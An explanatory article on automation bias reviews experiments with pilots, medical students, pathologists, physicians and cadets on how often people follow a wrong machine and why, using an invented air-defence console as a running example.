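# Automation bias, sensor checks and asking an AI system why: how operators can keep control of machine decisions

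## What is automation bias, and what are operators asked to check?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow the output of an automated system instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Psychologists began to study it under that name in the 1990s, mostly in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the flying and left pilots to monitor them. It matters wherever a person reviews a machine's conclusions before they are acted on, as in hospitals and military command posts, because the person is there partly to catch the machine's mistakes. Two proposals for making that easier are to let the person check the sensor data behind a decision and to let them ask the system why it reached that decision and not another.

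In an invented example, an operator (the person who supervises an automated system and can accept, reject or stop what it proposes) sits at the console of an air-defence battery that protects an airfield. A new track, the path a computer draws through successive radar echoes that seem to come from one object, appears on the screen with the label "hostile missile" and a recommendation to fire. According to the display, the object is fast, is losing height and is heading for the airfield. It has not answered the radio query to which friendly aircraft automatically reply with a code. The operator has one minute to decide. Refusing to fire on a real missile would let it hit the airfield, but the object may be a friendly jet returning with a broken transponder (the device that sends the reply), in which case approval would kill its crew. The operator can look at the radar echoes themselves, call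 a neighbouring battery that has its own radar, and check a list of friendly flights due back.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war had only ten seconds to veto a computer's solution.

### The operator as supervisor

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes how air defence gun crews used to find aircraft by eye and ear and fire on whatever threatened them. Once long-range bombers appeared and air defence began using missiles, which were too expensive to fire in barrages, someone had to choose which battery would fire one missile, or at most two, at which target. Computers took over more and more of that work as targets got faster, and the operator moved from working the weapon to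 supervising the computer that works it.

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. In the definition that Hawley and colleagues take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, one or more people continually give instructions to a computer and receive information from it, while the computer deals with the outside world through its own sensors and effectors (the parts that act, such as a launcher). In the battery, the machine senses, classifies and recommends, and the person approves or vetoes. The operator does not see the sky, so nearly everything they know about the track comes through the same computer whose conclusion they are supposed to judge.

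Sheridan also set out ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator altogether. Levels five and six matter most here. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts by itself. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, makes the same distinction in a five-level scale for weapons. If the operator freezes, or is still reading when the time runs out, the battery holds its fire under approval but shoots under veto. The invented battery works by approval, which makes its computer a decision aid, a system that gives advice and leaves the decision to a person. The Patriot operators with their ten seconds had only a veto. Patriot operators can also hand the engagement to the computer during a battle by switching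 from semi-automatic to automatic mode.

An approval button gives an operator little control if they press it every time. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, and that a human in the loop (a person whose agreement or supervision the system requires) cannot prevent all accidents.

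### Commission errors and omission errors

The standard definitions come from the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on several years of their joint work, describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

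An operator makes a commission error by approving a shot at a target wrongly labelled "hostile missile" when the neighbouring battery's radar shows a jet in level flight. An omission error occurs when a real missile is coming in but the computer raises no alert, so the operator doesn't look at the radar echoes that show it.

The definition of a commission error covers both operators who never consulted the other evidence and operators who consulted it, saw that it conflicted with the machine, and sided with the machine anyway. Making that evidence easier to see may help the first group but do very little for the second.

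One of Skitka's experiments used these definitions to count errors. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always accurate. Following a directive that the instruments contradicted counted as a commission error, and failing to respond to one of the six unannounced events counted as an omission error. The other forty students faced the same events with no aid. Students with the aid missed more events than those without it,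 and only that difference can be attributed to the automation, because people also miss events when they work unaided.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still describe automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. They conclude that it persists with new AI tools.

### Trust, complacency and the opposite fault

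Following a machine is often the right thing to do. If Skitka's students had had no gauges, only an aid whose directives were right 94 times in 100, following it would have been sensible, and nobody could fairly have called the six errors bias. Obeying the aid was a fault because the same screen showed better evidence. A wrong decision that agrees with a wrong machine is therefore automation bias only if the person had other evidence they could have used in the time available.

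Automation bias is also different from trusting a machine too much. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), distinguish trust from reliance, which can diverge. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty, and reliance is what the person then does. Skitka's students guessed on average that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, well below the true figure, yet they still followed them when they contradicted gauges the students knew to be accurate, so an inflated opinion of the aid cannot fully explain the bias.

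Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. It concerns how much a person checks, whereas automation bias concerns what the person bases the decision on. An operator who stops glancing at the radar echoes during a quiet night may be complacent even if the computer makes no mistake until morning. An operator who studies the echoes carefully, sees level flight, and still approves the shot because the label reads "missile" shows automation bias without complacency. The two overlap in omission errors, where someone has stopped looking because the machine usually raises the alarm. A system that almost never fails warrants few checks, so one missed failure does not prove that anybody was complacent.

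In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley classed both faults as misuse, meaning over-reliance that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. They contrasted it with disuse, the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Disuse can also do serious harm in air defence. Kahn and colleagues discuss a case of bias against the automation in AEGIS, the US Navy's ship-borne combat system.

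False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignored the base rate, meaning how often the thing to be detected occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that the battery's computer correctly labels 99 in 100 missiles and mistakes only one in 100 aircraft for a missile. If a thousand aircraft fly past for every missile, the computer will label about ten aircraft "hostile missile" for each real missile it labels correctly. About ten in eleven alarms will then be false, despite the computer's high accuracy. An operator who learns to ignore the label will usually be right, but will make a catastrophic mistake when the missile is real.

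A general warning to trust the machine less is therefore a poor remedy, because it would reduce commission errors but increase refusals of good advice. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust and distrust are the two kinds of mismatch. They add that trust can be more or less specific. An operator might have good reason to trust the radar's measurement of speed and much less reason to trust the label that the software derives from it. But even well-calibrated trust in each component reflects only how often that component is right over many tracks. To decide about the track on the screen, the operator needs information about that particular track.

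### Is the input true, and how did the machine get from it to the decision?

"Check before you approve" sounds like a single instruction. It contains two questions, and different evidence answers them.

An operator needs verification to find out whether the input is true, for example whether an object is really losing height or really failed to answer a radio query. Verification means testing the machine's output against evidence that does not depend on that output. To find out how the machine got from the input to its decision, the operator needs an explanation. A decision can pass one of these checks even when the other would have exposed a fatal mistake.

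In the first case, the sensor reading is false. A friendly jet with a dead transponder is flying level at high altitude, but a fault in the battery's radar makes it appear to be diving steeply at the airfield. The computer classifies the fast, silent object as a missile, and an experienced officer with the same figures would probably do the same. If the operator asks why, the system can answer completely and accurately that it relied on the object's high speed, steep dive and lack of reply. Because this reasoning is sound, the answer may even reassure the operator, although the dive is not real. The operator could discover the error by calling the neighbouring battery, whose radar shows level flight.

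Now let every reading be true. The jet really is coming down fast towards the runway, and its transponder really is silent. The neighbouring radar confirms the height, the speed and the heading, so verification succeeds, and the operator has more confidence than before in a label that is wrong. The fault lies in the classification rule, which counts anything above a certain speed as missile-like and gives great weight to a missing reply. This object's speed is above that threshold and quite ordinary for a jet. If the operator asks "why a missile and not a friendly aircraft?", an accurate answer would reveal how much of the decision rests on the silence. An operator who knows that transponders break, and that a jet is due home, can then see the gap. (This works only if the answer reports what in fact produced the label, which nobody should take for granted.)

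A failure caused by a bad reading looks identical on the screen to one caused by a bad rule. Either or both can lead the system to misclassify a track, and Hawley and colleagues attribute an unacceptable number of Patriot attacks on friendly forces to "track misclassification problems".

The early experiments on automation bias tested only the easier part of this checking. Skitka's students knew their gauges were always right, so they could tell whether a directive was correct by looking at them. They didn't have to consider whether a gauge had failed or how the aid had reached its advice. Operators in the field have no gauge that is always right. A second radar can also be wrong, and if both batteries use the same data feed, one fault can corrupt both.

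Input and reasoning are also harder to separate than the two questions suggest. "Losing height" looks like a reading, but a computer worked it out from several echoes after first attributing them to one object. If it joined the echoes of two aircraft into a single track, the dive never happened, and whether to call that a false input or bad reasoning is partly a matter of taste. An operator who compares the label with the displayed speed and height tests only the last step, while one who looks at the raw data, the sensor readings the machine used, tests the earlier steps as well.

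Sometimes both checks succeed and the decision is still wrong. A friendly jet that really is diving steeply with a dead transponder might match a missile on every quantity the radar can measure, and a reasonable rule would then mislabel it. Neither a second radar nor an accurate explanation of the rule would save the crew, but the list of flights due back might, if the operator checks it within the minute.

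## How often do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Agreement with an accurate machine is not by itself evidence of bias, because people who are usually right will agree with it most of the time anyway. If an aid picks the right one of two answers 94 times in 100, and a person who never looks at it is right 90 times in 100, the two will agree about 85 times in 100, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Counting only the cases in which both are wrong is a better measure of bias, but it includes some that the person would have got wrong without the aid.

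### How researchers measure the effect

Researchers make the aid give wrong answers on cases where they know the right answer. Then they have to find out what people would have done without the aid. They can give the same cases to people who have no aid, as Skitka did, and compare the errors. They can also ask each person for an answer, show the machine's answer, let the person answer again, and count the changes from right to wrong.

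The before-and-after method catches commission errors but not omission errors, because the experimenter makes people look at every case whether or not the machine raises an alarm. It probably understates the machine's effect on someone like the air-defence operator, who sees the label "hostile missile" before forming any view of the track. People rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first, according to Ziadeh and Knoche (2025, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*).

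The rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose a machine advises a person on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50. The person has the right answer at first in 40 of those 50, but switches to the machine's wrong answer in ten. Those ten switches are 1% of all the decisions, 20% of the decisions with wrong advice, and 25% of the 40 wrong-advice decisions in which the person was right at first. The 1% measures the damage across all cases, and it would shrink if the machine improved, even if people behaved the same way. The 25% measures how often people give up a right answer when the machine is wrong. Researchers have published all three kinds of figure, so 7% from one laboratory and 35% from another may describe similar behavior.

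### Students with a faulty aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the flight-task experiment with eighty students. Students with the automated aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. The aid therefore caused nearly all of the aided students' misses. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the aid's six wrong directives. Only one of them followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

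The 65% has no baseline. Unaided students could also have pressed a button when no gauge called for it, but Skitka reasoned that nobody can commit such an error without an aid to obey. The unaided students missed only 3% of events, so they probably pressed buttons wrongly only rarely.

According to the published abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones. They did so on the unannounced events, but over all 100 events the aided students did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84, according to Skitka's fuller report to NASA. The aid was right on 88 events, so on average its users scored about what they would have scored by copying it. In a follow-up with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, error rates were somewhat lower. On average, people missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives.

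Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured a baseline for commission errors. They asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient, and the rest were safe. The system gave no alerts in three of the cases, correctly warned about the dangerous drug in another three, and in the last three missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference from the same screen, and they had instructions to double-check every alert against it and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

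The students left out the safe drug in 64% of the cases with a false alarm and in 7% of those with no alerts, so the false alarm raised the rate by 57 percentage points. The rise ranged from 52 to 66 points across three levels of task difficulty, and neither harder cases nor interruptions made a significant difference.

The omission errors show why the baseline matters. When the faulty system stayed silent, students missed 78% of the dangerous drugs, which sounds like a collapse of vigilance. But they missed 49% with no alert system, so the false reassurance added only 29 points. Correct alerts cut the misses to 8%. On those rates, an alert system that caught only two dangerous drugs in five would do about as well as no system, and anything better would reduce the number missed. (This assumes that students would treat the silence of a better system in the same way, and it ignores the cost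 of false alarms.)

### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question using a task closer to air defence. They showed ten pictures of aircraft to each of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from features such as the shape of the wings and tail whether a plane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whom the experimenters described as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in training.

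People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure combines right and wrong advice, counting a person who corrected a mistake the same as one who made a new one, so it isn't a rate of automation bias. The study's main result has the same limitation. The probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know a little about AI, but strictly it shows only who is easiest to persuade. Their smaller analysis of participants who had done badly in practice rounds is more relevant. In that group, the share of switches that improved the answer rose from about half to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

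People also deferred to the human analyst. Among thoroughly tested advisers, the human swayed people more often than the algorithm did, but among advisers still in training, the algorithm swayed them more often. Some of what experimenters call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, and a comparison with people who get no advice cannot separate the two.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which a participant could work out the right answer from the picture. Members of the public changed to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 9.0% of these rounds, and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages seem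 to include rounds in which the AI's advice was right, because the totals match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. When Kahn and colleagues analysed wrong advice separately, adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

The table also gives rates for wrongly rejected advice, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, and the researchers conclude that both groups were much more likely to refuse good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion looks unreliable. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so wrongly rejecting its advice in 45% of all rounds would mean refusing about nine in ten correct recommendations. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most rounds they presumably had the right answer before any advice arrived. The count of "rejections"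 probably includes people who already agreed with the AI and had no answer to change. If so, it cannot show how often either group turned down help they needed.

The reason the cadets did better is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training with AI helped, but say they can't prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and people became more used to AI in that time. The cadets were also far better at the task during practice, when the public got only 52% right, but the gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores.

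### Doctors with wrong advice

Participants in medical studies are often qualified professionals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then did so again two weeks later with a working AI system's estimates on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. An answer counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum proportion of tumour cells for a common kind of DNA test.

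Pathologists changed a right answer to match the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 aided judgments (7%) of whether a sample was fit for testing. In another 29, right advice corrected a mistake. The AI introduced more errors than it corrected on this question, although it brought the pathologists' estimates closer to the truth on average. The 7% is a share of all aided judgments, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher. Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review found rates between 6% and 11% in other medical specialties.

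Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists disagree widely when they estimate tumour cells by eye, and one who looks at the same borderline image two weeks later might give an estimate on the other side of the 25% line even without the AI. The experiment had no second unaided round to show how often this happens. Still, the aided estimates moved systematically towards the AI's numbers, which chance alone would not produce.

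Advice from a language model had a stronger effect on the answers of 46 dermatology physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), each physician answered 16 examination-style questions alone, and could then revise their answers after seeing those of a model that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and the model gave wrong advice. The physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of these (35%), and in 15 of those 17 had judged that at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer.

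This was not a randomised trial, and people can change a right answer to a wrong one just by thinking again. The counts allow a rough check. Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, six of them when the model had agreed with the right answer. Those six are about 1% of the cases in which physician and model were both right at the start, far below the 35% when the model was wrong, so rethinking alone explains very little of the effect.

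The same physicians also relied on the model too little. It was right in nearly 88% of the decisions, more often than the physicians were even after seeing its answers. They would have scored higher by copying it every time. They accepted 110 corrections but refused another 61 that would have fixed a wrong answer. If every question counts the same, refusing good advice lowered their score in this test more than accepting bad advice did.

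Randomised experiments also show people following a machine that is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, cites one by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial that measured the harm from an AI that was rarely wrong. The model erred in 120 of 5,264 aided observations, and in 12 of those 120 a pathologist reached a wrong diagnosis by adopting its error. That is 0.2% of all aided observations, but one in ten of the model's errors.

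### Are careless volunteers to blame?

A sceptic could object that many participants in these experiments had no reason to care. Someone paid a few dollars to label pictures online saves time and loses nothing by accepting a bad suggestion. On this view, the experiments measure boredom, and an operator with lives at stake would behave quite differently.

The survey by Ziadeh and Knoche gives the objection some support. Among the studies of AI advice that they collected, they count nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies with a positive result recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others did use experts, but on work unlike their own. Where experts did their own kind of task, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four of the studies that found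 none were of this type. (The groups of positive studies add up to ten, not nine.)

That is a small number of studies, and the survey sorts them by whether they found the bias, not by how large it was. The studies also differed in more than expertise. Most of those that found the bias asked for predictions, which are hard for anyone to check, whereas a radiologist can look at the spot the software marked. The experts may have done better partly because their evidence was easier to check.

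*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), also described in the *International AI Safety Report*, tested whether motivation affects how well people catch a machine's errors. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers in the United States reviewed suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which they could check against tables from company reports. The researchers varied whether the first three suggestions were right, whether rejecting a suggestion meant extra work, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. The bonus had no consistent effect, which suggests that people don't accept bad suggestions only because they don't care. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. Every version of the task included suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people did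 with them than without. The effect of a bonus on online workers is also weak evidence of how people would act when a patient's life is at stake.

Tests of people doing their own jobs are better evidence against the objection. Skitka's colleagues also tested airline pilots in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the warning system falsely announced a fire during the flight, virtually all of them shut the engine down. Yet they wrote afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

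Clinicians have made errors with real patients similar to those the pilots made in a simulator. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clotting. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the earlier experiments and concluded that both experts and novices become complacent when they have several tasks at once, and that simple practice does not fix this.

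Expertise seems to reduce the bias. The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach's experiment gave the AI's estimates less weight, and the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as other people their age. Careless or unskilled participants probably inflate the rates, but the effect would still be there without them.

### What the numbers allow one to say about trained operators

The table gives, for the studies that allow it, how often people followed the machine when it was wrong.

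| Study | Participants | How often the machine was wrong | How often people followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Undergraduates | 12 of 100 events (6 of them wrong directives) | 65% of wrong directives |
| Lyell and colleagues | Senior medical students | Half of the cases with alerts | 64% of false alarms |
| Kahn and colleagues | Public aged 25 or under | About half of the rounds with advice | 18% |
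| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | About half of the rounds with advice | 8% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology physicians | About 12% of decisions | 35%, where they had begun with the right answer |

Averaging these rates would not show how often an air-defence crew would follow a machine that is wrong. None of the participants belonged to such a crew, and the only military group was cadets on an introductory international relations course, who sorted pictures of aircraft. The two highest rates come from students who saw the machine's output before answering. The lower rates come from experiments that required people to answer first, so the gap between 65% and 8% reflects the method as well as the people.

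A trained crew might follow a wrong machine less often than the students did, because crews know their equipment and have a great deal to lose. But they might follow it more often than the cadets did, because they see the label first and often have only seconds. A ten-second countdown did not make Rosbach's pathologists give up right answers more often, though they relied more on the AI's estimates and made larger errors when they did give way. Operators also get fewer reminders to check their machines, which fail far less often than an aid that is wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

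The evidence shows that qualified people sometimes follow a machine that is wrong, even when they have the right answer or the means to find it. Pilots, pathologists and dermatologists have all done so, too often for a human approval to count as proof that somebody has checked. But dermatologists who had the right answer kept it about two thirds of the time when the machine's advice was wrong, so the evidence does not show that people usually follow a wrong machine. Anyone who needs the rate for a particular console would have to plant false alerts during exercises, without telling the console's own crews which ones are false, and count how many they approve.

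## Why do operators repeat the machine's decision?

An operator who approves a shot at a friendly jet may never have looked at the neighbouring battery's radar, may have looked but not noticed that it showed level flight, or may have noticed and believed the computer anyway. To tell these cases apart, psychologists had to record what people looked at as well as what they decided.

Operators sometimes have good reason to accept a machine's decision without checking it. Checking takes time, and most checks of a good machine find nothing wrong, so a sensible operator with other work to do will skip some of them.

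### Attention goes where it seems to be needed

People monitor a machine quite well when they have nothing else to do, but they can miss its errors when they have other work and its reliability stays constant. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested volunteers in a flight simulation where an automated routine watched for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. Some volunteers only had to monitor the routine, while others also had to steer and manage the fuel. After about 20 minutes, the busier volunteers caught far fewer of the routine's misses if its reliability stayed constant than if it rose and fell every ten minutes. Volunteers who only monitored caught the misses efficiently in both conditions.

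In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model centered on attention. People with several tasks give less attention to the one that seems to be going well without them. How much less depends on the machine's record, how busy they are and what they think of automation in general. Nothing bad happens while the machine is right, which encourages them to watch it even less. Noticing a failure makes them watch more closely, but they notice few failures once they have stopped looking. In this model, complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on the same shift of attention.

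The model fits omission errors well. An operator who is answering the radio and writing up a log will probably not study the radar echoes until an alarm sounds. It is less obvious why an operator with one track, one label and a full minute to examine them would also make a mistake.

### Checking is work

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and found automation bias even when people had only one task. Those tasks usually involved diagnosing a problem and made it complicated to check whether the machine was right. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had mostly held that the bias occurs only when people juggle several tasks. The evidence linking the bias to complicated checking is fairly weak, because the studies reported the bias in very different ways and few tested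 it statistically against a group without the machine.

In the prescribing experiment with 120 medical students, the software logged every time a student opened the drug reference. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera used those logs to measure how much the students checked. In cases where students opened a reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references when they had no alert system, 27% when they had a faulty one and 18% when they had a working one. Fewer students looked up the dangerous drug when the faulty system did not flag it than when they had no system. When the system correctly flagged the drug, about as many looked it up as with no system, presumably because the alert directed them to it.

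Every student worked both with and without alerts, in random order, so the alerts very probably caused the drop in checking. It is less certain that the drop in checking caused more errors. Students who failed to look up the relevant drug made more errors, but careful students might both look up more drugs and make fewer mistakes for other reasons. That explanation also fits badly with the longer cases, where students spent a much smaller share of their time on references (20%, against 34% in the short cases) but made no more automation bias errors.

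Overwork doesn't seem to explain the errors either. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera cite an earlier analysis in which students who missed a dangerous drug had experienced lower mental load than those who caught it, and had apparently put in less effort. This fits poorly with Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that designers might reduce automation bias by reducing mental load. Designers could probably help by making a check easier, but people may only have less reason to think if the whole job becomes easier.

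### Looking without seeing

Students often repeated the system's mistake even after opening the right reference page. After a false alarm, 46% of those who looked up the drug still left it out, although the reference contradicted the alert. When the system failed to flag a dangerous drug, 46% of those who looked it up prescribed it anyway.

Some of this is ordinary misreading. With no alert system, 35% of the students who opened the reference for the dangerous drug still missed the problem. When the faulty system gave no alert, that share was only about 11 percentage points higher. The true effect may be larger, because the students who opened the reference without an alert were probably the more careful ones.

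Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied similar errors in people who supervised a simulated technical process with a diagnostic aid. They concluded that a person can follow a wrong diagnosis after checking only some of the relevant readings, seeing a contradictory reading but discounting it, or looking at the contradictory reading without taking it in. They called the last of these "looking but not seeing".

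It is hard to tell whether an operator discounted a piece of information or never saw it, because people's own accounts are unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that, afterwards, they tended to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been there. An operator who sincerely reports having checked the height of a track may also be misremembering. Confidence isn't much help either. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more, but those who had felt confident when working alone relied on it less.

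### Who answers for the decision?

Some people seem to feel that the machine has taken over the job. Skitka asked the students who flew with the automated aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly tended to have made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But the students answered after the flights, so someone who had simply been following the aid might have described this as off-loading responsibility only once asked.

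*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation bias errors. Mosier and colleagues also imposed accountability on their pilots, but it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers had not assigned that feeling, so these pilots may simply have been more conscientious. One possible reason for the different results is that professional pilots already know they will have to answer for a crash, so an experimenter's instruction adds little.

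In Skitka's follow-up experiment, pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 individuals, and both members of each pair were responsible for watching the instruments. However, one member, the co-pilot, also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, so their attention was divided. Skitka had considered that people might make less effort when someone else was also watching, which psychologists call social loafing. This would cancel out the benefit of a second observer.

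### Telling people to check, and letting them see the machine fail

In the same experiment, Skitka also varied what the students learned beforehand. One group heard that they *could* check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another that they *must*. A third group also heard that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and received an explanation of the two kinds of error. Half the students in every group saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive.

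The prompt had no effect. Students told that they must check followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check, but this difference was not statistically significant. Those taught about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the "could" group. None of the training reduced omission errors. That makes sense if omission errors come from wandering attention, because a person who isn't looking at a gauge gets no directive to remind them of the training.

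Skitka's questionnaire hints at what might work better. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong directives had followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). But causation could run in either direction, because students who checked would have found more of the aid's mistakes.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) avoided that problem in *Misuse of automated decision aids* by controlling who saw the machine fail. They trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and let only some of them see the aid fail during training. Verifying a diagnosis required certain information, and the researchers recorded how much of it people looked at. People generally looked at too little, and those who later followed a false diagnosis had been especially complacent. Those who had seen failures in training checked significantly more. Bahner and colleagues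 concluded that such training lowers the risk of following a wrong diagnosis but may not remove it. Manzey and colleagues later found that a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a period in which it worked well.

*Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring decisions, compared a warning about the AI system's errors with an instruction about responsibility. In one task, people warned of errors clicked on detailed information an average of about 22 times, compared with about 15 times for people told they were responsible for the decision and about 12 for the control group. Yet the group warned of errors spent less time on the candidates' information overall, roughly 231 seconds against 310. Each group had only about 30 people, and individuals varied enormously, so this is weak support for warnings and hardly any for telling people that they are responsible.

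### The case for not checking

So far the explanations treat skipped checks as lapses. An economist might see them as good sense. If someone is going to accept the machine's output unless a check turns up a mistake, then checking pays when

P(error) × P(catching it) × loss > verification cost

where the loss is the harm from acting on a wrong output and the verification cost is the time and effort of one check, measured in the same units. Suppose that the loss is 1,000, a check costs 5, and a person who checks catches 80% of errors. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, the average gain from a check is 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16. That is more than 5, so the person should check. If the machine is wrong 0.5% of the time, the gain is 4 and the person should not. The break-even error rate is 0.625%.

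A more accurate machine can therefore lead to more undetected errors. Over 10,000 outputs, the machine with the 2% error rate makes 200 mistakes, of which the person catches 160 and misses 40. The machine that is four times as accurate makes only 50 mistakes, but nobody checks its outputs, so all 50 get through. By the formula's standard this is still an improvement. The cost of checking drops to zero, so the combined cost of checking and missed errors falls from 90,000 to 50,000.

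Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, analyses the more realistic case in which people choose how long to check. Each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error than the one before, so a person who knows the machine's true error rate stops once the remaining risk is too small to justify another minute. The level of risk at which they stop depends on the stakes and on how quickly they find errors, not on how good the machine is. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The person then lets through an error in about 0.85% of outputs, whether the machine was wrong 2% of the time or 20%. A better machine saves checking time, but the finished work contains no fewer errors until the machine's own error rate drops below 0.85%, when the person stops checking altogether.

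The chance of catching an error is also unlikely to stay at 80% as the machine improves, because its errors become rarer and human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If rarity cut the catch rate in the example from 80% to 50%, a check on the better machine would be worth 2.5, half of what it costs.

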